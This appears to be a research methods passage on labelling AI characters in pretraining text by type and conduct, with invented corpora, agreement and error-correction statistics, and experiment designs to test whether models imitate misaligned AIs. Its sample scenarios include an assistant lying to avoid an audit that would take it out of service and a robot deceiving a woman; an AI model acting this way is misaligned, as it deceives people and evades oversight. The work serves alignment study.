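| Unit | What the tags record | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Robot and superintelligence, loyal and hostile | A search for hostile robots returns the novella |
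| Passage | A loyal robot in one scene, a hostile superintelligence in another | Scenes that only say "it" lose the type, and scenes with both AIs mix them up |
| Character | Pim is a loyal robot, and Oversight is a hostile superintelligence | The annotator has to follow each character through the whole text |

Tagging whole documents takes the least work. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a web corpus from the company Essential AI, gives each document a main label and an optional second one in each of 12 categories. Labels like these would record that the novella has two kinds of AI, but not which one is hostile.

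Tagging short passages works better for news than for fiction. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people talk about AI, kept only the newspaper text within two sentences of a search term, which gave passages averaging 84 words. This works when a long article mentions a chatbot once. In a novel, the sentence identifying Pim as a robot may be a hundred pages from the decision that matters for the tag.

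Passage labels are also hard to combine. An analyst can average passage scores for, say, the amount of conflict, but a novella that is half about a robot and half about a superintelligence doesn't depict an AI halfway between the two.

Tagging characters is usually worth the extra effort, because the resemblance hypothesis is about which characters a model comes to resemble. However, *Story Imprinting* put the rival characters in its main experiments in separate stories, so it is less clear how well a model distinguishes two characters in the same story.

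Developers mostly add or remove whole documents, so each character's record should include the document's identifier and a rough estimate of how much of the text concerns that character. An opinion piece about AI and jobs has no AI character and needs only one record for the whole document.

### Annotating a sample

A large language model can do most of the annotation with a short prompt like this one:

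> List every AI in the document below. Include robots and other artificial minds, but skip ordinary devices. For each AI, give its name or description, then choose its body, ability, technical basis and role from the values in the attached list. After each answer, quote the exact words from the document that support it. If no words support an answer, write "unspecified". Do not use anything you know about the character or product from elsewhere. If the document only discusses AI as a class, write "AI in general". If it does not discuss AI at all, write "none".

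The quotes make the labels much easier to check. A program can reject any answer whose quote doesn't appear word for word in the document. The program can't check whether the quote supports the answer ("the robot laughed" is no evidence of a human-like body), but a person can do that in a few seconds without reading the whole document.

The ban on outside knowledge stops the model from adding details about HAL from the novel to the record for a film review. The prompt also leaves out the publication date. Storing the date separately and using it to infer the technical basis afterwards is safer, because an analyst can then tell which answers came from the text.

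A model may also answer "unspecified" too readily, since that answer doesn't require a quote. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which identifies language models named in scientific articles, addresses a similar problem by allowing "uncertain" only when the passage lacks the information. A developer can check for overuse by having people search a few dozen of the "unspecified" documents for evidence the model missed.

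The order of the options can also affect the answers. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.1 405B to sort web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, shuffling the categories for every page and including five worked examples of difficult cases. Even on pages where the model was confident, a different shuffle changed 2% of the topics and 3% of the formats. Changes at that rate are small for a common category but could be serious for a type of AI that appears in only 3% of documents.

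They also cut each page off at 50,000 characters. Few web pages are longer than that, but novels are, and Oversight might not appear until the last third of the book. The annotating model should read long works in sections and carry forward a list of the characters it has found.

People should label part of the sample without seeing the model's answers. Jaworski and Sutton had one person label their passages, then reviewed every case where the person and the classifier disagreed. This corrects many mistakes, but not those that the person and the classifier both made.

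### When "the AI" is not a language model

An annotating model that reads "the AI refused to open the door" may tag the AI as a language model, because an AI that talks in recent text usually is one. This risk is plausible but hasn't been measured. It would inflate the language model category, which matters most if models come to resemble AIs of their own kind.

The quickest check is to pull out every "language model" answer whose quote contains neither a technical term nor a known product. If most of these quotes refer to the system only as "the AI", the annotating model is assigning the tag without evidence.

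Documents from before 2020 provide another check, because language-model assistants hardly existed then and should almost never appear in them. *Who Put the I in AI?* reports nearly 100 occurrences of the phrase "I am an AI" in the Pile, a collection older than ChatGPT, and these would make a convenient test set. The correct tag for those speakers' technical basis is "unspecified" unless the surrounding text describes it.

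A developer can also replace "the AI" with "the machine" in a few hundred vague documents and annotate them again. Neither phrase identifies the technology, so the answer shouldn't change. Annotating the documents with a different language model is a weaker test, since it may have the same bias. If the problem appears, the prompt should include several vague examples with "unspecified" as the correct answer, and the developer should then repeat the checks on new documents.

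### Training a cheap classifier

In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) carried out almost this whole procedure with different labels. To find out how much storytelling Dolma contains, they rated three-sentence passages on 11 features, such as conflict and sensory detail.

One member of the team annotated 400 passages by hand, and two other people repeated part of the work. The team compared three language models with the human ratings and chose Gemma 4 31B, which was accurate enough and cheap to run. Gemma labelled 25,000 passages. The team then trained RoBERTa, a much smaller model, to reproduce Gemma's labels (a technique called distillation) and ran it on about 13 million passages.

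For most features, the researchers tested the small classifier on the half of the hand-labelled passages that they had not used to choose and test Gemma. The classifier's average agreement with people was 0.68, on a scale that works like Cohen's kappa. People agreed with each other at 0.75 on features of the characters and 0.69 on features of the setting, so distillation lost fairly little. The hand annotation was slow, and agreeing on how to apply the 11 features took several months.

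*Essential-Web v1.0* shows that the method works on a far larger scale. It used a classifier with 0.5 billion parameters, trained on the output of a 32-billion-parameter model, to label 23.6 billion documents. The classifier ran 50 times faster than the larger model, but the job still took about 90,000 GPU-hours.

Its results also show why a developer has to check every category. After distillation, average agreement with two stronger models fell only from 0.74 to 0.71, but agreement on one category, which records clutter left over from extracting a web page's text, fell from 0.74 to 0.27. A good overall average could easily hide a similar drop in the category for androids.

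A lightweight classifier may also read too little of the document. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) tested one that read only the first 512 tokens. Its accuracy was 2.1% lower than the fuller model's on how timely a page was, which is usually clear from the opening, but 17.4% lower on the type of document. AI characters often first appear late in a document, so the classifier should read the text around each mention. Marking the name in question, as *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* did for its annotating model, also helps the classifier judge the right "Claude".

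Rare types need extra training examples. If one passage in a thousand contains an android, 25,000 random passages will include about 25. The developer can oversample passages with words such as "replicant", but should record how likely each passage was to be chosen. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this for content that breaks its rules. Pinterest samples suspicious posts more heavily, then gives each one less weight in the final estimate so the oversampling doesn't inflate it.

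### Agreement on a rare type

Before trusting any classifier, the developer needs to know whether two careful annotators would give the same answer. Suppose two people code the same 1,000 documents for androids:

| | Second coder says android | Second coder says no android |
|---|---|---|
| **First coder says android** | 30 | 15 |
| **First coder says no android** | 15 | 940 |

The two coders agree on 970 of the 1,000 documents (97%), but a coder who never used the "android" tag would still agree with the other on 95.5%.

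Cohen's kappa allows for this by comparing the observed agreement with what chance would produce. Each coder says "android" in 4.5% of documents. By chance, both would say it in 0.045 × 0.045 of the documents and neither would in 0.955 × 0.955, which adds up to 0.914. So

kappa = (0.970 − 0.914) ÷ (1 − 0.914) ≈ 0.65.

This is respectable but well below 97%. It is also imprecise because so few documents involve an android. A rough 95% interval is 0.53 to 0.77.

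Kappa also depends on how common the type is, so it can mislead in the opposite direction. If the coders had agreed that 485 documents depict an android and 485 don't, with the same 30 disagreements, kappa would be 0.94. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives a similar example, in which 88% agreement yields a kappa of 0.18 or 0.77 depending on how evenly the answers are split. A lower kappa for androids than for robots therefore doesn't prove that the android definition is worse.

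It is best to report the four counts along with kappa for each type. The counts also show how often one coder agrees when the other says "android", which is easier to interpret than kappa. Here the coders agree 30 times out of 45, or two-thirds of the time. Reading the 30 disputed documents will usually show whether the definition is unclear or a coder was careless.

The same caution applies when language models are the annotators. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) had three models label the same set of answers. The models nearly always agreed on one rare label because all three almost always marked it absent, but their low kappa showed that they disagreed about which answers it applied to.

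### Correcting the count

A classifier can be right about most documents and still be wrong about nearly half of those it flags. Suppose 3,000 of 100,000 documents contain an android. A classifier with 80% recall and a 2% false-positive rate would correctly flag 2,400 of them and wrongly flag 1,940 of the other 97,000 documents.

| | Documents | Flagged as android |
|---|---|---|
| Contain an android | 3,000 | 2,400 |
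| Do not | 97,000 | 1,940 |
| **Total** | **100,000** | **4,340** |

The tagger flags androids in 4.3% of documents, when the true figure is 3%. Of the 4,340 documents it flags, 2,400 contain an android, so its precision is about 55%. Precision can be even lower for rarer labels. Jaworski and Sutton's classifier flagged 40 of the 474 passages they checked as describing harm that AI had caused, and all 40 flags were wrong.

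If the developer knows both error rates, a standard formula called the Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the true share:

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

Here that is (0.0434 − 0.02) ÷ (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.03, or 3%.

The developer has to estimate the error rates from documents that people have checked. For a rare type, the false-positive rate matters much more than recall, as Dobi and colleagues emphasise. The next table applies the formula to the same reported 4.34% with slightly different error rates.

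| Recall | False-positive rate | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 3.0% |
| 70% | 2% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 2% | 2.7% |
| 80% | 1% | 4.2% |
| 80% | 3% | 1.7% |

A one-point error in the false-positive rate changes the corrected share a great deal, while a ten-point error in recall hardly matters. Suppose people check 1,000 documents without androids and find that the classifier wrongly flagged 20. The true false-positive rate could plausibly be from 1.3% to 3.1%, which puts the corrected share between about 1.6% and 3.9%. Much of the checking should therefore go into documents that don't contain the type. The formula also becomes unstable when recall is close to the false-positive rate, because it then divides by a number near zero.

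A different correction, prediction-powered inference, doesn't require separate error rates. People check a random sample, and the developer subtracts the classifier's average error in that sample from its result for the whole corpus. If the classifier tags 4.5% of the sample and people tag 3.1%, its figure is 1.4 points too high, so a corpus-wide figure of 4.3% becomes 2.9%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples.

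Neither method works if the checked documents are unlike the rest. A classifier will make many more mistakes about androids in phone reviews than in fan fiction, so error rates measured on one won't apply to the other. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that a larger checked sample narrows the uncertainty but doesn't remove this problem. The developer should check documents from each major source and correct for errors in each source separately, especially before comparing types of AI that appear in different sources. The developer should also check separately for errors in the type label that tend to occur with errors in the behaviour label.

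Correcting the total also doesn't fix any individual label. A developer who upsampled the 4,340 flagged documents would also upsample 1,940 that don't depict an android. The simplest remedy is to have the large model reread every flagged document, which is only about 4% of the total. If the large model kept 95% of the documents that do depict androids and rejected 90% of the false alarms, 2,280 correct documents and 194 false alarms would remain, and precision would rise from 55% to 92%. Rereading wouldn't recover the 600 android documents that the classifier missed, so a developer who plans to do it can set the classifier to flag more documents.

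## Combining the type tag with behaviour labels

A developer deciding which documents to add or remove needs to know how the AIs in them behave, as well as how often each type appears. Some types probably misbehave in text much more often than others. Superintelligences tend to appear in stories and essays about catastrophe, while chatbots mostly appear in product reviews and news reports, where they seldom do anything dramatic.

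The table describes an invented corpus of 1,000 documents of equal length. Each depicts one AI, which is either aligned or misaligned.

| Type of AI | Documents | Misaligned | Share misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| Robot or android | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| Chatbot or assistant | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **330** | **33%** |

Suppose only the depicted AI's behaviour matters, so that every misaligned document does one unit of harm to the model and every aligned one does none. If 80% of superintelligence documents and 10% of assistant documents are misaligned, the average superintelligence document does 0.8 units of harm and the average assistant document does 0.1. Someone with only the type tags would conclude that superintelligence documents are eight times as harmful, although type has no effect.

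The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If every superintelligence document did one unit of harm regardless of how the AI behaved, and no other document did any, misaligned documents would average 0.48 units and aligned ones 0.06. Someone with only the behaviour labels would blame the AI's bad conduct, even though conduct has no effect in this example.

Statisticians call this confounding. It also affects experiments that remove documents. Removing all 330 misaligned documents would remove four-fifths of the text about superintelligence and reduce its share of the corpus from 20% to 6%. If the model then behaved better, the developer wouldn't know whether the cause was the change in the conduct depicted or the change in the types of AI depicted. The blocklist that Tice and colleagues used has this problem, because much of it flags a document only if it mentions an intelligent machine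 and also contains a negative word.

### Type and conduct in real text

Nobody appears to have published counts of AI behaviour in a web corpus, broken down by type of AI. The claim that pretraining text portrays chatbots favourably and superintelligences unfavourably is plausible, but it rests on people's impressions.

Osawa and colleagues came closest to producing a measured table. They scored 115 fictional AIs for friendliness to humans, from 0 to 1, and reported the average for each of four clusters.

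| Cluster | Number of AIs | Example | Average friendliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-type | 46 | Astro Boy | 0.84 |
| Infrastructure | 25 | Skynet | 0.82 |
| Machine | 18 | Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" | 0.58 |
| Buddy | 26 | HAL 9000 | 0.56 |

This doesn't fit the expected pattern very well. The infrastructure AIs have the broadest abilities and so are the closest of the four types to superintelligences, yet they are almost as friendly as the human-type characters. Skynet seems to be atypical of this cluster. The paper marks none of these differences as statistically significant, though a rough calculation from its averages and spreads suggests that the gap between human-type and buddy AIs is larger than chance would explain.

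The table is still a poor guide to a training corpus. Experts chose the works for their diversity, impact and originality, so a minor story counts as much as one that thousands of web pages discuss. The researchers also used friendliness to help form the clusters, so the types depend partly on behaviour, and some association between the two would be unsurprising. A developer should define types without reference to behaviour to avoid building in the same association.

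Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, studied the synopses of 113 films. They used software to group the text by vocabulary, then arranged the groups by whether the AI was an individual or a system and whether it was for or against humanity. They found all four combinations. The groups are based on vocabulary and don't count characters, and a few franchises dominate them. *Star Wars* supplies much of the text about individual AIs that support people, and *Terminator* much of the text about those that attack them. A corpus with many *Terminator* fan pages could make robots in general look hostile.

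Other studies measure conduct but not how it varies by type of AI. The Stat Significant blog post *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* reports running a classifier on more than 24,000 Wikipedia film summaries. The AI was a villain about half the time, and this share had stayed roughly constant for seventy years.

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, got a much more negative result. They had a language model recall important decisions by AIs and robots in 824 films, television series, novels and science books, and asked people which actions they would want the machine to take. On the 51 questions that people labelled, the fictional machines' decisions matched human preferences only 21.2% of the time. The results are compatible, because a film with a friendly robot may still contain a bad decision, and Sermanet and colleagues looked specifically for moments of ethical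 choice. But a developer who used one of these figures to estimate how a corpus depicts AI would get a very different estimate depending on which figure they chose.

### Weighted exposure

If some types of AI influence a model more than others, a plain count of misaligned documents is misleading. A developer can instead calculate a weighted share, which this formula defines:

E = Σ wₜmₜ ÷ Σ wₜnₜ

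Here E is the model's weighted exposure to misaligned AIs, and t is a type of AI. There are nₜ documents depicting that type, and the AI is misaligned in mₜ of them. The resemblance weight wₜ is how much each document of that type counts, and Σ means the sum over all types. Only the ratios between the weights matter, since doubling all of them leaves E the same.

Suppose the model will be a chat assistant, and the developer guesses weights of 0.2 for superintelligences, 0.3 for robots and androids, and 1.0 for chatbots and assistants. In the invented corpus,

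E = (0.2 × 160 + 0.3 × 120 + 1.0 × 50) ÷ (0.2 × 200 + 0.3 × 300 + 1.0 × 500) = 118 ÷ 630 = 18.7%.

Weighting makes the corpus look much better than the unweighted figure of 33% does, because most of the bad behaviour is by AIs that the developer assumes the model will mostly ignore. It also changes which documents seem most worth removing.

| Documents removed | Share misaligned, equal weights | Share misaligned, resemblance weights |
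|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 18.7% |
| 160 misaligned superintelligences | 20.2% | 14.4% |
| 120 misaligned robots and androids | 23.9% | 13.8% |
| 50 misaligned chatbots and assistants | 29.5% | 11.7% |

With equal weights, the developer should remove the superintelligence documents. But with the resemblance weights, removing 50 documents about assistants does more good than removing 160 about superintelligences.

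Removing the superintelligence documents reduces the weighted amount of misaligned text by 160 times their weight, and removing the assistant documents reduces it by 50 times theirs. It is therefore better to remove the superintelligence documents if their weight is more than 50/160, or about 0.31, of the assistant documents' weight. The guess of 0.2 is below that threshold, so it favours removing the assistant documents, but a guess of 0.35 would favour removing the superintelligence documents.

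Nobody has measured these weights, let alone precisely enough to distinguish 0.2 from 0.35. The tracer experiments give some reason to suspect that an AI's kind matters less than its manner, so the weights for different types might be nearly equal. A developer could apply the same formula to groups based on manner, but would need weights for those too. Until somebody measures the weights, it is sensible to repeat the calculation with several sets of them and be wary of any removal that looks best under only one.

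Document length can also change which documents to remove. If the superintelligence documents were novels ten times as long as everything else, and influence depended on the amount of text, each would count for 2.0 instead of 0.2. Their weighted share would then be 41%, and they would again be the ones to remove. Counting tokens avoids this problem only if every token matters equally, which is doubtful for a novel mostly about other characters.

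E also describes only the text. An exposure of 18.7% doesn't mean the model will misbehave 18.7% of the time, or even that lowering the figure will help. OpenAI's chat tests suggest that some bad examples may help a model, in which case the formula gives them the wrong sign.

### Estimating the effect of type and conduct together

Better data could replace the guessed weights. Suppose an analyst has an influence score for each document, like those of Grosse and colleagues, which estimates how strongly it pushed the model towards a particular misaligned answer. Leaving out the robots to keep things simple, the analyst could fit this regression to the scores:

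yᵢ = β₀ + β₁Aᵢ + β₂Mᵢ + β₃AᵢMᵢ + εᵢ

In this regression, yᵢ is the influence score of document i. Aᵢ is 1 if the document depicts a chatbot or assistant and 0 if it depicts a superintelligence. Mᵢ is 1 if that AI is misaligned and 0 if it is aligned. The regression estimates the four β values, and εᵢ is the part of the score that the labels don't explain.

Suppose the average scores come out as follows. These are invented too.

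| | Aligned | Misaligned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Chatbot or assistant** | 1 | 6 | 5 |

β₀ is the average for aligned superintelligences, which is 2. β₁ is the difference between aligned assistants and aligned superintelligences, which is −1. β₂ is the effect of misalignment among superintelligences, which is 1.

β₃ is the interaction term, and it measures how much more misalignment matters when the AI is an assistant. Misalignment adds 5 points for assistants and 1 for superintelligences, so β₃ is 4. If models learn conduct mainly from AIs of their own kind, β₃ should be positive. That would be the affinity effect from *Story Imprinting*, applied to likeness in kind.

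By the same numbers, the effect of conduct is one-fifth as large for superintelligences as for assistants, so superintelligences get a relative weight of 0.2. A regression without the interaction term would assign both types the same effect of misalignment, about 3.3 points in this corpus, which is far too high for superintelligences and too low for assistants.

Unfortunately, the interaction is hard to estimate when type and conduct are strongly associated. The analyst needs enough documents in all four cells of the table, and the invented corpus has only 40 aligned superintelligences and 50 misaligned assistants. If scores within each cell have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of β₃ is

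σ × √(1/160 + 1/40 + 1/50 + 1/450).

Influence scores could easily vary a lot between documents. If σ is 10, the standard error is 2.3 and the 95% interval for β₃ is about −0.5 to 8.5, so the analyst couldn't rule out that type makes no difference to the effect of conduct. If the same 700 documents were spread evenly over the four cells, the interval would be 1.0 to 7.0.

Collecting more text at random does little to solve this. A million more documents about well-behaved chatbots would lower the standard error only from 2.31 to 2.26, because most of the uncertainty comes from the two small cells. If only 5 of the 500 assistants were misaligned, the interval would widen to between −5.5 and 13.5. If none were, the data would contain no information about β₃, and many statistics programs would drop the term.

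A nearly empty cell can also be unrepresentative. Five documents about misaligned assistants might all report one incident, such as Kevin Roose's conversation with the Bing chatbot. The regression would then attribute the peculiarities of that conversation to assistants in general, and the standard error would be too small because the formula treats the five reports as independent.

The best remedy is to search for the rare combinations, such as benevolent superintelligences and treacherous chatbots, and label more of them. Merging types also puts more documents in each cell, but it may combine types that the analyst wants to compare. A developer could instead generate the missing documents, though a model asked for a story about a superintelligence may also change the setting, stakes and tone. *Story Imprinting* gives a similar example with human characters, in which naming MIT in a prompt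 might also produce characters who have high incomes and live in Boston.

Genre needs the same care, because superintelligences appear more often in fiction and assistants more often in news. Adding a term for genre helps separate the effects of genre and type, but only if the corpus contains some fiction about assistants and some nonfiction about superintelligences.

### Matching conduct to the right character

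All of these calculations need a behaviour label for each character, not just for each document, because one document can depict AIs that behave differently. Stat Significant points out that *Terminator 2* sets a heroic AI against an evil one.

Labelling only whole documents can cause large errors. Suppose 60 of the 160 documents about misaligned superintelligences also feature a loyal robot. If the analyst gave every AI in a document the document's behaviour label, those 60 loyal robots would be counted as misaligned. The share of robots labelled misaligned would rise from 40% to 50%, when the correct figure with the loyal robots included is 33%.

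*SciFi-Benchmark* is a useful template for the records because it ties each decision to a particular AI at a particular moment. HAL can then have one entry for running the ship and another for refusing to let an astronaut back in. Its method of filling in the entries is less suitable for tagging, since Sermanet and colleagues relied on a language model's memory of each work. In one case, the model wrote that Skynet attacked humanity to preserve the planet, when in the film it sees humans as a threat to itself. An annotator relying on that entry would label Skynet's motive as misguided benevolence instead of self-preservation.

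The label should also describe what the AI does in the end. Tice and colleagues' aligned documents often describe an AI that considers a misaligned action and then rejects it. Such a document may contain as many words about deception as one in which the AI deceives someone. In the film synopses that Peiro and colleagues analysed, the words typical of supportive AIs included "fight", "battle" and "destroy", because those AIs were helping people in a war. A classifier that relied on violent vocabulary would label many of these supportive AIs hostile.

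### Behaviours that only some types can show

Unlike a robot, a chatbot can't break someone's arm, but it can invent a citation, which a welding robot has little opportunity to do. If both behaviours are labelled only "misaligned", a comparison between types of AI is partly a comparison between kinds of harm.

Suppose that in 90 of the 120 documents about misaligned robots the robot injures someone, and in the other 30 it lies. Of the 50 documents about misaligned assistants, 35 show the assistant inventing facts and 15 show it lying. The analyst can fairly compare the two types only on lying, the one behaviour they share, which occurs in 10% of all robot documents and 3% of all assistant documents. This comparison rests on 45 documents instead of 170.

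Most types of AI can lie, disobey an instruction, resist shutdown and manipulate people, so these behaviours are the best ones for comparing types of AI. Chatbots by definition can't commit physical violence, so that combination of tags will have no documents however large the corpus is. Sermanet and colleagues tagged the manner of misbehaviour separately, with physical violence as one of the categories, and a training corpus needs similar tags.

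A test that consists only of conversation could also produce a positive interaction term just because it lets the model imitate some behaviours but not others. A chat assistant can't copy a robot's punch, so documents about violent robots may seem harmless in such a test, while documents about assistants that invent citations would show an effect.

The definition of "misaligned" can also favour some types of AI over others. WALL·E's job is to compact rubbish, but it departs from that job to look after a seedling it finds. *SciFi-Benchmark*'s labellers unanimously approved of saving the plant. If "misaligned" meant disobeying a programmed duty, WALL·E would count as misaligned, along with many other sympathetic film robots that outgrow their original purpose. Chatbots in news reports rarely have that kind of story. Labelling obedience and benefit to people separately avoids building this difference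 into the comparison.

### Checking for double standards

Annotators, whether people or language models, may judge the same act more harshly when a robot does it than when an assistant does. Films about robot uprisings could easily create this bias. Part of the association between AI type and behaviour would then come from how the documents were labelled rather than from what they depict.

A developer can check this by changing the type in a passage and labelling it again. Take this invented example:

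> Mrs Hale asked whether the clinic was still open. The robot knew that it was, but told her it had closed, because it did not want her to go out.

Replacing "robot" with "assistant" doesn't change the act, the motive or the consequences, so the behaviour label shouldn't change either. Different people should label the two versions, or a language model should label them in separate conversations, because a labeller who sees both will probably make the labels match.

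Suppose annotators label 200 such pairs, with these invented results:

| | Assistant version misaligned | Assistant version not misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot version misaligned** | 70 | 24 |
| **Robot version not misaligned** | 8 | 98 |

Annotators called 47% of the robot versions misaligned and 39% of the assistant versions. The labels differed in 32 pairs, and the robot version got the harsher label in 24 of them, which is evidence of bias. If type made no difference, we would expect about half of these pairs to go each way, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time (McNemar's test).

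In the main corpus, the share of misaligned AIs is 30 percentage points higher for robots than for assistants. A bias of 8 points would explain about a quarter of that gap. The developer could reduce the bias by rewriting the instructions, or by hiding the type from whoever labels the behaviour, for example by replacing "robot" and "assistant" with "the system". Hiding the type works only in passages that don't otherwise reveal it.

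*Story Imprinting*, which used a similar swap to compare universities, warns that the method works only when a few substitutions can capture the difference between characters. Changing one noun can't turn a robot that pins a man against a wall into a chatbot, and having a language model rewrite the whole scene would introduce other changes. It is better to discard such passages and accept that the check covers only acts that both types can perform.

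Some differences in judgement are also reasonable. "The robot refused to move" may describe a blocked fire exit, while "the assistant refused to move" hardly means anything. The developer should start with some passages originally about robots and some originally about assistants, and have someone read the pairs that got different labels. If changing the type altered the consequences, the pair isn't evidence of bias.

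### Arguments about a type

Many documents express a view about a type of AI without depicting an AI's behaviour. An essay may argue that a superintelligence would destroy humanity, and a columnist may complain that chatbots are making students lazy. An annotator who labels the essay "superintelligence, misaligned" has recorded the writer's prediction as if the essay had shown an AI behaving that way.

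Suppose 60 of the 160 documents about misaligned superintelligences in the invented corpus are essays like this. Without them, 100 of the remaining 140 superintelligence documents depict misalignment, or 71% instead of 80%. The essays may still influence a model, as the statements about Pangolin did, but they need a label of their own. The behaviour field can hold "no conduct depicted", and a separate field can record what the writer expects of the AI.

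Opinions about a type can also differ greatly from how it behaves. *Public vs Media Opinion on Robots* (2019) sorted tweets by sentiment and by the category of robot they discussed. Sex robots attracted the most negative comments of any category, but they were also the second most prominent category in the positive groups, with about twice as many supporters as opponents. The disagreement was about whether such robots should exist, so a sentiment classifier would label many of these tweets negative even though no robot in them had done anything wrong.

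Thought experiments are harder to classify. *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes an argument about badly chosen goals using an imagined AI that converts everything into paperclips. *SciFi-Benchmark* treats this AI as a character with a decision to make, alongside HAL and Skynet. That seems reasonable when the text describes a particular AI taking a particular action, even an imaginary one. If the author only remarks that a superintelligence might be dangerous, there is no action to label. Marking thought experiments as hypothetical would let an analyst compare the AIs in them with those in stories and news reports.

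## Testing whether the type of AI matters, and acting on the result

The resemblance weights are still guesses, but an experiment could measure them. A developer writes a large set of stories that would work with any type of AI, makes an assistant version and a robot version of each, and gives each version an aligned or a misaligned ending. This produces four sets of documents. The developer adds each set to the same ordinary training text, trains a separate model on each mixture, and measures how often each model misbehaves.

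This factorial design pairs each type of AI with each kind of conduct. Treacherous assistants may be rare in a natural corpus, but here the developer can make all four combinations equally common, so type and conduct are no longer confounded.

The four sets should contain the same number of tokens and appear at the same points in training. Tice and colleagues suspected that changing the order of their data had caused some of the fluctuations in their models' test scores. Minder and colleagues avoided this problem when training a comparison model that would not learn from harmful documents. They left the documents in place but switched off learning on them, so every other document appeared at the same point as in the unfiltered run.

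The developer should give every model the same post-training and test each one before and after. A difference that disappears after post-training matters little in practice for that post-training recipe, though another recipe might preserve it.

### Changing the type and nothing else

Generating the robot and assistant versions separately would change more than the character's type. The university stories in *Story Imprinting* avoided this problem with placeholder substitution, in which the writing model left a gap wherever the name would go. Each story had about five gaps, and a second model checked that it contained no real names. So when the researchers swapped the tracers, the two training sets differed only in the names.

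The same method works for a label. In this invented template, TYPE stands for "assistant" or "robot":

> The TYPE found the error an hour before the accounts were due. Mrs Okafor asked whether they were ready to send. An honest answer would mean an audit, and the auditors would take the TYPE out of service for a week.

In the aligned ending it points out the error, and in the misaligned one it tells her the accounts are ready. Apart from the label, the text before the ending is the same in all four versions.

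Filling a gap in the template can't give the AI a body, because a body changes what can happen in the story. A robot with arms could hide the ledger or block the office door, and Mrs Okafor could remove its battery. If the template leaves all this out, a developer who found no difference would have learned only that the word "robot" has little effect. A story with metal hands and charging docks might still make a difference.

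*Story Imprinting* suggests a compromise. One model wrote the dialogue for its spreadsheet stories and another added the narration, so the researchers could vary the narration while keeping the dialogue fixed. A developer could similarly narrate the same dialogue once with a chat window and once with a machine at a desk. This comparison is less controlled than filling a gap, since the narrating model may make its robots colder or clumsier. Someone should therefore compare the characters' manner in a sample of the finished stories.

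### What it takes to detect a difference

Suppose the models misbehave at these rates:

| Character in the stories | Aligned endings | Misaligned endings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Robot | 20% | 24% | 4 points |

The interaction is 10 − 4 = 6 points. If assistants have a resemblance weight of 1, dividing 4 by 10 gives robots a weight of 0.4.

If each percentage comes from 1,000 independent answers, the standard error of the interaction is

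√[(0.20 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.24 × 0.76) ÷ 1,000] ≈ 0.027,

or 2.7 points. The 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 11.2 points, which only just excludes zero. An experiment of this size would miss a true 6-point interaction about four times in ten. The weight is vaguer still, with an interval from roughly 0 to 0.8. In the earlier example of weighted exposure, the choice of documents to remove depended on whether a weight was above 0.31, and this experiment couldn't settle a question like that.

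The calculation also leaves out variation between training runs. Two models trained on the same documents with different random seeds (which set the starting weights and other chance details) won't behave identically. Tice and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat their runs, and their error bars show only variation across eight versions of the prompt. They do cite research suggesting that training is surprisingly stable across seeds.

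Much depends on whether that is true here. The next table shows how many runs would give an 80% chance of detecting the 6-point interaction, assuming 1,000 answers per run. Its costs are based on Tice and colleagues' estimate of about $35,000 to train one of their models from scratch, including post-training.

| Standard deviation between runs | Standard error with one run per set | Runs needed per set | Total cost for four sets |
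|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.7 points | 2 | $280,000 |
| 1 point | 3.3 points | 3 | $420,000 |
| 3 points | 6.6 points | 10 | $1.4 million |
| 5 points | 10.4 points | 24 | $3.4 million |

Asking more questions is a poor substitute for more runs. With a standard deviation of 3 points, even unlimited questions would only reduce the requirement from ten runs per set to eight. Asking the same hundred questions ten times each helps even less than asking new ones, because the repeated answers aren't independent.

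Adding the stories late in training is much cheaper. Tice and colleagues tried a short final stage of only a billion tokens, half of them from synthetic documents. Judging by token counts, such a run uses about 1% of the computing of a full run, even with post-training included. Forty of them would cost about $14,000. But Minder and colleagues warn that small experiments may underestimate the benefits of changing pretraining text. A clear result from late training would justify paying for some full runs, but a null result wouldn't rule out an effect of early exposure.

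The developer should also decide in advance how to measure the interaction. If misaligned endings raised misbehaviour from 5% to 10% for robots and from 40% to 45% for assistants, the interaction would be zero in percentage points. But the odds of misbehaviour would roughly double for robots and rise by less than a quarter for assistants.

### Tracers and a human control

Tracers could answer part of the question with fewer runs. For example, when someone says they are confused, the assistants in the stories could mention otters and the robots could mention octopuses. One model can learn both habits, so chance differences between runs should affect the comparison less. The developer would then repeat the training with the animals swapped. *Story Imprinting* got a clear result for universities with four seeds per arrangement.

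A human character with a third animal makes a useful control. If the model picks up the human's habit as readily as the assistant's, being the same kind of character probably matters little, and the developer would do better to tag the character's manner. The preliminary comparison of AI and human characters suggests this, but a fair test should include a situation where kind is likely to matter. For example, the habit could start when the character hears that a replacement arrives on Monday, which would be a newer model for the AIs and a new employee for the human.

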